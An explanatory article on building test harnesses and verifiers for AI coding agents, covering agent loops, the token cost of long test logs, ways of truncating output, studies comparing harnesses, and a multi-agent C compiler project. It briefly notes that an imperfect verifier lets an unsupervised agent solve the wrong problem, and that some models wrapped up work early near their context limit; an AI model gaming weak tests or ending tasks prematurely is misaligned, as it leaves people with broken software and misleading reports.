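# Designing test harnesses and verifiers for AI coding agents

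## Coding agents, test harnesses and verifiers

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop in which it edits files, runs commands and reads the results. Earlier programming assistants completed a line or wrote a single function, and the programmer had to check whether the code worked. An agent can check the code itself, mostly by running tests, which are small programs that feed known inputs to the code and compare its output with the right answer. A person working alongside the agent can also catch mistakes, but when the agent works alone for hours or days, tests are nearly the only source of correction, and a fault in them can become a fault in the software.

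Much of the practical advice on building such tests comes from a single project. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, whose company makes Claude, described how he had 16 agents write a C compiler from scratch with almost no human involvement. He wrote a good deal about test scripts and very little about prompts because of how an agent gets its information.

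### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes first-hand the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other coding agents work similarly. Suppose the task is to fix a function that fails its test. The agent harness, a program around the model, builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the task. The model receives the prompt as tokens, which are whole numbers that each represent a word or part of a word, and outputs new tokens, in this case a request to run the test.

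A model can only produce text, so the command has not run yet. The agent harness runs it, captures the output and appends that text, called the observation, to the conversation. Then it sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model might next request the source file, then an edit, then another run of the test. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no further request. Nothing in the loop checks at that point whether the work is correct.

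Two properties of this design matter for anyone who writes tests. The first is the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account in one call, including its own reply. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code lists every message, file and command output among the window's contents, and warns that performance degrades as the window fills. When a conversation passes a set number of tokens, Codex replaces it with a shorter version meant to represent it, which is called compaction. Some simpler harnesses don't do this, and a run ends when the window is full.

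The other property is repetition. If the fixed opening of the prompt has P tokens and each turn adds a tokens on average, then over N turns the model takes in

NP + aN(N − 1)/2

tokens in total. With an opening of 10,000 tokens, 1,000 more per turn and 100 turns, that makes about 6 million, although the conversation never grows much beyond 100,000. Providers soften the cost by caching, that is, by reusing the computation for the part of the prompt that has not changed, and Bolin notes that with caching the work of running the model grows linearly instead of quadratically. Cached text still takes up room in the window, though. A test command that prints 10,000 tokens on turn 10 of 100 puts the same 10,000 tokens in front of the model 90 more times, unless the harness shortens or removes them.

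### Agent harness, test harness, verifier

Carlini uses "harness" both for the script that keeps his agents running and for the scripts that test their compiler. These are different pieces of software, and a third thing needs its own name.

The agent harness is the program already described, which runs the model's commands and controls what text the model sees. Many papers call it a scaffold. Claude Code and Codex are agent harnesses. The test harness is the set of scripts that run the tests and report the results to the agent. The agent runs it like any other command and receives its report as an observation. The verifier is whatever determines that a task is done correctly, usually a set of tests and a rule for what counts as passing.

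Suppose an agent has to fix a login page, and the team's script prints 3,000 lines each time it runs the tests. If the team shortens old messages in the agent's conversation, it has changed the agent harness. If it rewrites the script to print only the failing tests, it has changed the test harness. If it adds a missing test for an empty password, it has changed the verifier, and a program that was previously accepted may now be rejected.

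People confuse the test harness with the verifier because the two often share the same tests. The difference is clear in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. The agent may run any test it likes while it works, but the benchmark's own tests, applied afterwards, determine whether its solution passes. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking existing ones. The guide, which calls the verifier a "grader", also separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, that claim is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

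In a long unsupervised project, the tests that guide the agent often also determine when it is done, with no separate evaluation at the end.

### The C compiler project

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can execute. Carlini asked for a C compiler that could build the Linux kernel, which is written in C. The agents wrote it in Rust, could use only Rust's standard library, and had no internet access.

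The machinery was plain. A short script started Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.6, gave it a fixed prompt and, when the session ended, started another, without end. The prompt described the goal and told the model to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of what it was working on, choose the next piece and carry on until the result was perfect. Sixteen such loops ran in parallel. Each session worked in a fresh container, an isolated environment that holds only what the script puts there. (Isolation had its uses: one agent accidentally killed every running shell, its own loop included.)

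The agents shared their work through git. Each one copied the common repository into its container, worked on the copy, merged in the other agents' finished changes and pushed its own. Carlini used lock files to keep two agents from working on the same task. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to a folder called current_tasks. If two agents claimed the same task, git's synchronisation forced the second to pick another. The agent removed the file after pushing its changes.

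The agents had no coordinator and no other channel of communication. Most worked on whatever problem seemed most obvious next. Carlini gave a few agents standing jobs: one merged duplicate code, others worked on the compiler's speed and the efficiency of the code it produced, another criticised the design from the viewpoint of a Rust developer, and one maintained the documentation.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the project used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, and cost just under $20,000. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V. The compiler can also build large programs such as PostgreSQL and FFmpeg, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" suite. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not build any large real-world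 project.

Carlini reports several limitations. On x86, the Linux kernel starts in a 16-bit mode, and the new compiler's code for that phase exceeded 60 kilobytes, above Linux's limit of 32, so the compiler calls GCC for it. Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn compiled pieces into a finished program, were still buggy, and he used GCC's for the demonstration video. The compiler builds many projects but not all. Even with all optimisations on, its output runs less efficiently than GCC's with all optimisations off. Towards the end, new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked, and Carlini could not fully prevent this even after he added automatic checks on each change.

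The agents had worked against compiler test suites throughout the project, so the 99% score on such suites shows more about how well they met that target than about how the compiler handles untested programs. Outsiders have since run their own checks on the finished compiler.

### Notes for the next session

"Most of my effort went into designing the environment around Claude," Carlini writes, and by environment he means the tests and the feedback they give. Part of that effort addressed a problem unrelated to compilers. Every session began in a new container with an empty conversation, so anything the previous session had learned, such as that a certain repair had already failed twice, was lost unless it had been written to a file.

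ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* summarizes Anthropic's earlier work on long projects, including the company's comparison of agents to engineers who work in shifts. An engineer who starts a shift with no memory of the last one needs a handover note. Carlini's instructions therefore told the agents to maintain extensive README files, which explain how a project is laid out, and progress files, which give its current status, and to update both often. Agents stuck on a bug frequently also kept a running document of failed approaches and remaining tasks. Sessions could learn about each other only from these notes, the lock files and the git history.

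Other practitioners have adopted similar habits. Artem Bredikhin, whose comment InfoQ (2026) quotes, compares each new context window to amnesia. He recommends feature lists in a structured format, progress recorded change by change, and a start-up script so that every session begins with a working program. The reasoning is plausible, but Carlini reports no comparison run without such files, so it is less clear how much they help. A progress file that is out of date or wrong would presumably mislead every later session that relies on it. The start-up script has an advantage here because a program that fails to start is evidence of a problem even if the progress file says otherwise.

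### How much the agent harness changes

Carlini's account contains no trial that keeps the model fixed and varies only its surroundings. Several studies from 2026 do this for one part of the surroundings, the agent harness, and their results are more mixed than enthusiasts for harness engineering would expect.

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's command-line agent harness, with the same self-hosted Qwen3 model. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with ten minutes per task, for a total of 3,500 runs. The share of solved tasks varied between 23% and 39% with no significant trend, and one of the earliest releases scored highest. But token use rose by over 70%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest.

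Some of the jumps have identifiable causes. Between versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5, published a day apart, token use rose by 52% while the solve rate stayed at 26%. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attributed the rise to a rewrite of the search tools and a new way of formatting tool output for the model, which they inferred from the code without testing each change separately. Both changes had passed all of the project's automated tests, which checked that the software ran but not how an agent behaved with it. Across all releases, changes to context management and to the layer that communicates with the model coincided most often with a loss of quality.

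Some of the variation in solve rate between releases is probably real, but a good part is probably luck. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute it to the releases because the two runs of each task agreed 87.7% of the time. But by a rough calculation, that rate of disagreement, averaged over 100 attempts per release, would spread the solve rates of 35 identical releases over about ten percentage points, compared with the observed range of sixteen.

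Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested whether a model performs better under its own company's harness than under a neutral one. The study ran Claude Opus 4.8 under Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 under OpenAI's, then ran both under deepagents, which works with models from any vendor. Each combination of model and harness attempted the same 80 tasks twice. The tasks came from three private codebases and from programming contests held after the models' training data ended, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. The study used hidden tests to score every result and limited each run to 20 minutes.

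On average, the choice of harness made no measurable difference to correctness. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of tasks under its native harness and 50.0% under the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% and 54.4% respectively. For Opus, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 points in favour of the neutral harness to 7.5 points in favour of the native one, so the study cannot show that the two are equal. Opus's results also varied by task type: the native harness trailed by 9 points on repository tasks and led by almost 24 on contest problems. Arjmandi chose that division after seeing the data, and only 19 of the tasks were contest problems, so the pattern needs further testing.

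The harnesses differed much more clearly in behaviour. With Opus 4.8, the neutral harness hit the time limit in 32 of 160 runs and the native one in a single run. The median session under the neutral harness made about twice as many tool calls. Each solved task cost an estimated 1.3 to 1.6 times as much, but 58 runs left no usage record, so the neutral harness could actually have been cheaper. Over the whole study, 81 graded runs hit the time limit, and in 22 of them the agent was still working although its code already passed the hidden tests.

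Neither study could separate the effect of changing the harness from the variation between repeated runs. Liu and Han (2026) measured both in *What Does a Harness Buy?* They ran seven models through Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode and the very small mini-SWE-agent, and also reran combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Rerunning the same combination also altered 13%, and changing the model altered 26%. No harness led consistently. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest on some models, but three to four times as much on another.

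This fits what others have measured. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report differences of 0 to 8 points in the solve rate and up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which pairs three models with three harnesses, the task explains 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Some pairings show larger effects. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tests seven harnesses with ten models, one model's rate of full success varies by 13.5 points across the harnesses. The harness may also matter less for stronger models. In published scores collected by the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the older GPT-4o ranges from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

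The harness does matter in some cases, for reasons that bear directly on long unsupervised work. In Liu and Han's data, OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, probably because of how it handled replies that hit the length limit. Claude Code told the model to continue after such a reply, but OpenCode did not, and 34 of its attempts ended there. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) deliberately produced a bigger effect by limiting a model's context window to 20,480 tokens. The model solved 72 of 169 tasks with a version of the harness that shortened old tool results and interrupted repetitive behaviour, against 43 with a version that kept everything. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the gap almost disappeared.

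Most benchmark tasks end within minutes and rarely strain a large context window. An agent that repeatedly runs a big test suite may strain it badly, so comparisons on short tasks probably understate how much the differences matter in a project like Carlini's. These comparisons also don't vary the tests, which may matter a lot. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, with harness, programming language and length of run held constant, runs in which the agent tested its code after the last edit had about twice the odds of success. The correlation held for all three models, though an agent close to a solution may simply be more likely to run a final test.

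Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that harnesses rely on assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. For example, Anthropic had added context window resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached the limit. Carlini's test scripts likewise rely on assumptions about Opus 4.6, so a team using a newer model has reason to check them before copying his design.

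Three problems shaped that design. The first is that a test run can print thousands of lines, which take up context the model needs for the task. Carlini calls this context window pollution. The second is that a model cannot tell how long a command takes and, in his experience, will spend hours running tests if nothing stops it. He calls this time blindness. The third is that the verifier must, in his view, be nearly perfect, because otherwise an agent left alone will solve the wrong problem.

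## What long output does to an agent

Long output costs money each time the model rereads it. It can also make the model's work worse, though that effect is harder to calculate.

### Paying for the same log many times

Every call to the model carries the whole conversation so far. Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, gives the number of tokens in the prompt at turn t as

Cₜ = C₀ + (o₁ + r₁) + (o₂ + r₂) + … + (oₜ₋₁ + rₜ₋₁)

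Here C₀ is the opening prompt, o is the text the model produced at each earlier turn, and r is the observation that followed it. A token added at turn 10 therefore counts again at every later turn, unless the agent harness removes it.

Providers charge for all these readings, but they discount most of them because of prefix caching. To process a prompt, a model computes intermediate values for each token, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. When a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored values for that shared beginning (the prefix) and compute only the rest. In an agent loop, each request is normally the previous one with some text added at the end, so nearly all of it is reusable. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a cached token costs a tenth of the normal input price on most Claude models and less on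 the newest. Storing new text for five minutes costs 25% more than the normal input price.

Suppose a test run at turn 10 of 100 prints a log of 25,000 tokens, or roughly 100,000 characters. The model reads the log on each of the 90 remaining turns, for a total of 2.25 million tokens. At $0.30 per million cached tokens, Anthropic's list price for Claude Sonnet 4.6, this costs about $0.68. (The first reading costs a few cents more because the log is not in the cache yet.) Without caching, it would cost $6.75. If the test script had printed a 200-token summary instead, the 90 readings would have cost about half a cent with caching.

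At the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, the same log costs 45 cents with Claude Opus 5.5, about 23 cents with Sonnet 5.5, and about $1.13 with Opus 4.6, the model Carlini used. If each of his nearly 2,000 sessions had lasted 100 turns and included one such log, the logs would have cost roughly $2,200, or about a tenth of the project's cost.

An agent usually runs its tests more than once, though. If it runs the same suite every ten turns from turn 10 to turn 90, the conversation ends up with nine logs, and re-reading them costs $3.38 at the Sonnet 4.6 rate. The logs alone take up 225,000 tokens, more than a 200,000-token context window can hold.

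An agent can save money by having a weaker model summarize an observation and putting only the summary into the conversation. Kumar calculates that, if the summary is very short, this saves money once the number of remaining turns exceeds the weaker model's input price divided by the main model's cached price. With prices of $0.15 and $0.30 per million tokens, the ratio is 0.5, so a single remaining turn is enough. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the log, though the amount saved does.

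The caching discount is also easy to lose. The stored text must match exactly, so a change near the start of the conversation forces the provider to process everything after it again. By default, a stored prefix expires five minutes after the start of the last request that used it. If the agent waits ten minutes for a test run, the prefix has expired by the time the results arrive, even if the run printed only a single line. For a 100,000-token conversation with Opus 5.5, the input for the next request then costs about $0.50 instead of $0.02. Anthropic also offers one-hour storage, but storing text that way costs twice the normal input price.

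With some models, a long log also makes the rest of the conversation more expensive. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs five times as much per token once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, and the higher price applies to the whole request, including the cached part. A 25,000-token log can push an 80,000-token conversation past that threshold. For its other recent models, Anthropic charges the same rate per token up to a million tokens.

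### How a fuller context affects the work

The extra text costs only a few dollars, so it matters mainly if it also harms the agent's work. That is harder to establish than the cost, because much of the evidence comes from outdated models.

*CORVUS* (2026), a paper on keeping duplicate file contents out of an agent's context, summarises the older findings. Models often underused information in the middle of a long prompt, and their usable context was sometimes much shorter than advertised. Longer input could lower performance even when the model found the right information. According to *MatClaw* (2026), a 2025 report by Hong and colleagues found that performance fell measurably as the input grew, whether or not the added text was relevant. Many people call this problem "context rot". These measurements are now dated, but they still influence how people build agents. MatClaw, an agent for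 materials science, limits its context to 200,000 tokens on models with an advertised limit of a million. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls the length at which quality starts to suffer the effective context window, and notes that it is often much smaller than the hard limit.

More recent models still have the problem, at least on difficult tasks. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, among others, on inputs of 128,000 tokens and in some cases up to 365,000. The leading models did well on several of the simpler tasks, but every model's performance dropped sharply as the tasks became harder. So a model that can find one line in a long log may still fail to answer a question that requires more reasoning over the same log.

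*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured the effect of length more directly by testing 11 models, including Qwen3 Coder and GLM 4.6 from 2025, at several context lengths. Performance fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. It fell most on questions that required combining facts from several documents, where Qwen3 Coder's score dropped from 93% to 61%. The study used documents rather than test logs, but an agent looking for the common cause of 40 failures in a long log has a similar task.

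An agent's mistake at one turn also stays in the conversation and can affect the next. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a 2025 experiment in which web agents that succeeded on 40 to 50% of short tasks fell below 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history. The information they needed was still in the context window. Most failures came from losing track of the goal or repeating unproductive steps. Another 2025 study in the review found that coding agents in long conversations increasingly re-read files and repeated tool calls that had already failed, adding more text to the conversation each time.

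Anthropic reports similar trouble from its work on agents that build complete applications. Its models tended to lose coherence on long tasks as the context window filled. Sonnet 4.5 also had a habit of wrapping up early near the limit, which the company calls context anxiety. Compaction alone was not enough to fix this, so Anthropic turned to context resets. A reset ends the conversation and starts a new agent with an empty window and a written handover that describes the state of the work and the next steps. This takes extra tokens and time, and the handover has to include everything the new agent needs.

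Opus 4.5 largely stopped showing context anxiety, so Anthropic removed the resets from this harness and relied on automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, the agent that wrote the code for a music production program worked coherently for over two hours in one session. Carlini's loop also used Opus 4.6 but started each session with an empty conversation, which is effectively a reset, and used progress files to carry information between sessions. A team with a newer model may not need resets to prevent context anxiety, but resets also keep old test output from accumulating.

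### Is it the length or the number of steps?

In most of these agent studies, the conversation gets longer as the agent takes more steps, so it is hard to tell whether the length or the number of steps hurts performance. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that it is the number of steps. If each step succeeds with probability r, a task of H dependent steps succeeds with probability r to the power H. If r is 0.95, the agent completes about 66% of 8-step tasks and 19% of 32-step tasks, even if the context stays short.

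To separate the explanations, Mittal gave nine models simple synthetic tasks, such as tracking account balances through a series of operations, in three forms: one instruction per turn with the full history, one instruction per turn with a shortened history, and all the instructions in a single prompt. Success fell faster with the shortened history than with the full one, although shortening it should have helped if length were the main problem. Each doubling of the number of operations lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69 with the shortened history and by 0.44 with the full one. The single-prompt form started from a lower level of success but declined at about the same rate as the full-history form.

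This is a good reason not to cut an agent's history blindly, but it is weaker evidence about test logs. Shortening the history removed some of the model's earlier work, which later steps depended on, while most of a 3,000-line log is about tests that passed. The tasks had at most 32 operations, so the conversations were presumably far shorter than those in which other researchers found problems. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are small and old. Mittal's projections for longer tasks are also hard to reconcile with the formula. With the paper's average r of 0.61, the formula predicts a success rate of about 2% for eight steps, but the paper gives 42%.

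*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes a real harness that deleted a third of all tool results while the context window was 93% empty. It chose them by position, regardless of their value. When the agent could get the information another way, the deletions caused extra work but did not lower accuracy.

An agent probably gains more from a shorter history when it is closer to its context limit. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared five ways of managing context across four models and four window sizes, keeping the rest of the agent loop fixed. Managing the context helped more as the window got smaller, and most of the benefit came from preventing runs from failing because the conversation no longer fitted. Lewis's results with a small and a large window fit this pattern. With a large window, the case for brief output rests more on cost and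 on the weaker evidence about quality.

### Hiding old output or summarising it

An agent harness can shorten the conversation by summarising old turns or by hiding old observations. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods. In a preliminary study with GPT-4.1-mini on 50 tasks, observations made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, an open-source agent harness. The model's reasoning and commands made up the rest.

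The main experiment tested three models from 2025, two of them both with and without extended reasoning, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with up to 250 turns per run. It compared three versions of SWE-agent. The first kept everything. The second used observation masking, which kept the ten most recent observations, replaced each older one with a short note that some lines had been omitted, and left the model's reasoning and commands intact. The third waited until 31 turns had accumulated, then used a separate model call to summarize the oldest 21.

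| Model | Solved: all kept | Solved: masking | Solved: summaries | Cost per task: all kept | Cost: masking | Cost: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51 | $0.46 | $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29 | $0.61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
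| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56 | $0.24 | $0.25 |

Masking old output cut the cost by more than half in four of the five configurations. The exception was Qwen3-32B with thinking, whose runs had a median of only 15 turns, so there was little old output to hide. In four configurations, neither masking nor summarising made a statistically significant difference to the solve rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking did significantly worse with both methods, and its solve rate fell by nine points with summaries.

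Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7% of the total cost, partly because each summary call processed uncached text. Runs also tended to last longer with summaries than with masking. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. That is plausible, but with Qwen3-32B, masking lengthened the runs instead.

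They also tried masking old observations first and summarising only when a run gets long. On 50 tasks, this combination cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. It also solved 2.6 percentage points more than the version that kept everything, but that is only about one task. Kumar cites a comparable result for AgentDiet, another system for shortening an agent's history, in which a simple deletion rule saved almost as much money as the best learned summariser, with pass rates of 58% and 60%.

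The number of observations to keep needs testing for each agent harness. Keeping ten worked best in SWE-agent but made results much worse in OpenHands, another open-source harness. There, the researchers had to keep 58 before masking did as well as summarizing. They suspect this is because OpenHands leaves failed attempts in the history, so its last ten turns contain less useful information.

Masking also makes prefix caching less effective. Each turn, the harness replaces another old observation with a placeholder, and the provider has to reprocess everything after it. Masking still saved money, but a test script that prints less avoids the problem, because the harness doesn't have to change text the provider has already cached.

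### How long observations usually are

Kumar's data suggest that shortening observations would save less money than expected for many coding agents, even if observations make up most of the conversation, because most are already short. Kumar re-examined 600 published runs, 150 for each combination of two harnesses (SWE-agent and OpenHands) and two open-weight models (Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5). Depending on the combination, the median observation had between 118 and 286 tokens, and nine out of ten were shorter than about 750 to 1,260 tokens. The longest had between 12,854 and 33,494, but large build logs appeared only near the 99th percentile.

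More than half of all observation tokens came from edits, because the editing tool sends the updated code back to the agent. The agent is still working on that code, so cutting it is riskier than cutting an old build log, which the agent can often do without.

Kumar then checked what separates expensive runs from cheap ones. The number of turns alone explained 84% of the variance in the logarithm of cost, and the average size of observations explained 4%. The tenth of runs with the most turns had a median of 168 turns, compared with 36 for the tenth with the fewest. The longer runs cost seven times as much, although their observations were only about half as long. Anyone who wants to make such an agent cheaper should probably first find out why it takes so many turns.

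These findings do not settle whether long test output is a problem in a project like Carlini's. Kumar acknowledges that the link between turns and cost is partly mechanical, since the cost of a run is a sum over its turns. Doubling the number of turns multiplies the cost by about 2.3, however, which is more than this alone would produce. Observations can also make up much of the total cost even if they explain little of its variation. They accounted for 66 to 74% of the growth of the conversation. If a harness could shrink every observation to a twentieth of its size, at no cost and with no loss of quality, it would cut costs by 48 to 60%.

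In Kumar's simulations with several cut-off sizes, shortening only the largest observations saved much less. When the cut-off left nearly every observation unchanged, the savings fell towards zero and became losses in two of the four combinations, because large observations were rare and some came too late for the savings to add up. The 25,000-token log from turn 10 would cost about 4 cents if it appeared at turn 95. A suite that runs often from the start of a long session is much closer to the turn-10 case.

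The collection Kumar used also leaves out runs that reached their turn limit or that the harness stopped early. An agent that keeps rereading a huge log until it runs out of turns would therefore be missing from the data, and Kumar cannot say how much longer the observations would be with such runs included. Even among the remaining runs, 367 of 600 contained at least one notice that a tool had cut its output, and most agents responded by narrowing their search.

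The study's most important limitation is that its agents used tools designed to return little text. The tools show part of a file, run one particular test or list search results, and Kumar attributes the small median to this design. SWE-agent also cuts very long observations, but only above 100,000 characters, which is far too high to explain a median of a few hundred tokens. An agent that runs a compiler's whole test suite from an ordinary shell gets whatever the script prints, up to the harness's limit, so the person who writes the script has to keep its output short.

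## Cutting and storing test output

Carlini says the test script should print at most a few lines and write everything important to a log file, where the agent can find it when needed. Each error in the log should have the word ERROR and the reason on the same line. The script should also compute summary statistics in advance so that the agent doesn't have to.

The single-line rule exists because agents often search files with grep, a command that prints only the lines containing a given word. If the script writes ERROR on one line and the reason on the next, a search for ERROR shows that something failed but not why. The agent then needs another turn to see the reasons.

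### A raw log and a five-line report

Suppose a compiler's test suite has 1,000 tests and 37 of them fail. The raw output has one line for each passing test and about 40 lines for each failing one, with the command, the expected output, the actual output and a stack trace. At 60 characters per line, that makes 2,443 lines and about 147,000 characters, or some 37,000 tokens. The agent still has to count the failures and work out which of them belong together. A better script would write all of this to a file and print only a short report:

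```
1000 tests: 963 passed, 37 failed, 0 not run
ERROR x24 compile: struct return not supported (first: abi_017)
ERROR x9 run: output differs from expected (first: shift_004)
ERROR x4 compile: unexpected token static (first: decl_112)
Full log: logs/run_0142.log (one ERROR line per failed test)
```

The report is about 290 characters long, or roughly 70 tokens. It gives the agent the totals, the largest group of failures, one test to start with in each group, and where to look for more. A search for ERROR in the log returns 37 lines, which is only a few hundred tokens.

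A script can group failures only by what it can observe, such as the error message with file names and line numbers removed, so its groups are guesses about the cause. The 24 struct failures probably come from one missing feature, but the nine tests with wrong output could be failing because of nine different bugs. The script should also limit how many groups it prints. If a broken build produces 200 different messages, it should print the largest few groups and the number omitted.

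Searching a log for the word ERROR is only useful if the word is rare. In *LogDx-CI*, a comparison of ways to shorten build logs, Oin (2026) found two logs where such words were too common. In a 31,000-line log from the Rust compiler's tests, words such as "error" and "failed" also appeared in ordinary progress messages, so filtering for them still left 161,000 tokens. The same filtering left 359,000 tokens of a 10,000-line Node.js log. A script can prevent this by starting only failure lines with ERROR, so that the agent can search for the word at the start of a line.

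Printing nothing is also a mistake. Many command-line programs produce no output when they succeed, but empty output looks like a failure to a model, according to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions based on building one desktop harness and testing ten others. It recommends replacing an empty result with a sentence such as "(completed with no output)". For tests, it is better to report how many passed, failed and did not run. "0 failed" would be true even if a configuration error kept every test from running, whereas "0 passed, 0 failed, 1000 not run" shows the problem.

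### Which part to keep

A team can rewrite its own test script to print less, but compilers, package managers and older test programs print far more than a few lines, so something has to cut their output before the model sees it. Most of that output can be removed. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that, in the runs it analysed, agents later used only 27% of the tokens in tool output and never used 36% of the outputs at all. But it is hard to predict which text the agent will need, and if the wrong part is cut, the agent has to make an extra call to get it back.

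Suppose an agent harness limits each result to 8,000 characters and receives the raw log from the example. If it keeps only the start of the log, the model gets about 55 of the 1,000 tests and, if the failures are evenly spread, two of the 37 failures. It doesn't get the totals, which test programs usually print last. Keeping the start works better for compiler errors, since the first error often causes later ones.

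If the harness keeps the end instead, the model sees the totals and the last few failures but loses whatever went wrong early on, such as a failed download that made later steps fail. Dropping the middle keeps 4,000 characters from each end, so the model sees the opening lines and the totals but still misses nearly all of the failures. Without a notice at the gap, the beginning of one error message can also appear to continue into the end of another.

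All three rules cut at a character position, which can leave half a line or half a record. A harness can instead keep whole records, such as lines, tests or list entries. It adds records until the next one would exceed the limit, then states how many it left out. Because each record is complete, other programs can still read the result. When the output contains several lists, the harness can keep some entries from each so that none disappears entirely.

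Filtering by content keeps matching lines wherever they are in the log, but it loses failures that don't match the pattern. For example, when the operating system stops a program that has used too much memory, the log may contain only the word "Killed".

Saving the full output to a file and showing the model a preview loses nothing as long as the file exists, but the model has to retrieve the rest.

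Oin's comparison tested some of these rules on logs from 35 failures in GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests projects automatically. The median log was about 5,000 lines long. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini each received a shortened log and had to diagnose the failure in a single reply. Diagnoses gained points for identifying the right type of failure, files and evidence, and lost points for false claims. In a second test, Sonnet 4.6 started from the same shortened logs but had up to five turns and could search the full log.

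| What the model received | Tokens per case | Score, single reply | Score, with search | Searches per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole log | 275,248 | 0.353 | 0.688 | 1.68 |
| The last 200 lines | 6,108 | 0.614 | 0.710 | 0.69 |
| Lines matching failure words, with some context | 88,355 | 0.639 | 0.722 | 1.20 |
| Matching lines, or the last 200 lines if those exceed 120,000 tokens | 19,753 | 0.666 | 0.735 | 1.00 |
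| A summary by GPT-5 mini | 537,638 | 0.664 | 0.749 | 0.37 |
| The output of RTK, a condensing tool, in log mode | 810 | 0.249 | 0.689 | 2.60 |

Models did badly when given the whole log, partly because many logs were too long for them, and in those cases they gave no diagnosis. RTK's log mode kept so little of the log that the models were confidently wrong in 13% of cases. Another RTK mode removed the comparisons between expected and actual output, which the models needed.

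Keeping only the last 200 lines scored almost as well as the best methods and used less than a third as many tokens as any of them. Oin estimates that adding more logs could move the averages by 0.05, so the ranking near the top is uncertain. Oin also chose the 120,000-token threshold using the same 35 logs, which probably favours the combined rule. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the correct answers, and only one person checked them.

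When the model could search the full log, the gap between the best and worst of all 11 methods shrank from 0.42 to 0.06. With a poor starting text, the model mostly just searched more. This suggests that giving an agent access to the full log matters more than finding the best way to cut it. But each log came from a single failed job, so the results may not apply to a suite with dozens of unrelated failures.

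More careful filtering also loses some information. *LogSieve* (2026) removes low-information lines from build logs. On logs from 20 Android projects, it removed 42% of the lines. Given the shortened log, a model chose the same failure category as it did with the full log in 80% of cases. In the rest, its answer changed, though not necessarily for the worse.

### How a pipe can hide a failure

An agent can also cut output itself by piping a command into tail, which prints only the last lines it receives:

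```
./run_tests.sh | tail -n 20
```

Piping test output through `tail -20` can make a failed test run look successful. A command returns an exit status of zero if it succeeds and another number if it fails. By default, a pipeline returns the exit status of its last command, here `tail`, which succeeds even if tests failed. If the agent adds `&& git push` to publish the code only when the tests pass, the shell publishes the broken code anyway. An agent harness that shows the model the exit status also shows zero, so the model can discover the failures only if the last 20 lines mention them.

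In Bash, `set -o pipefail` fixes this by making a pipeline return the status of the last command in it that failed, or zero if they all succeeded. The setting applies only to the current shell, so if the agent harness starts a new shell for every command, the setting has to be included in each command or in the script.

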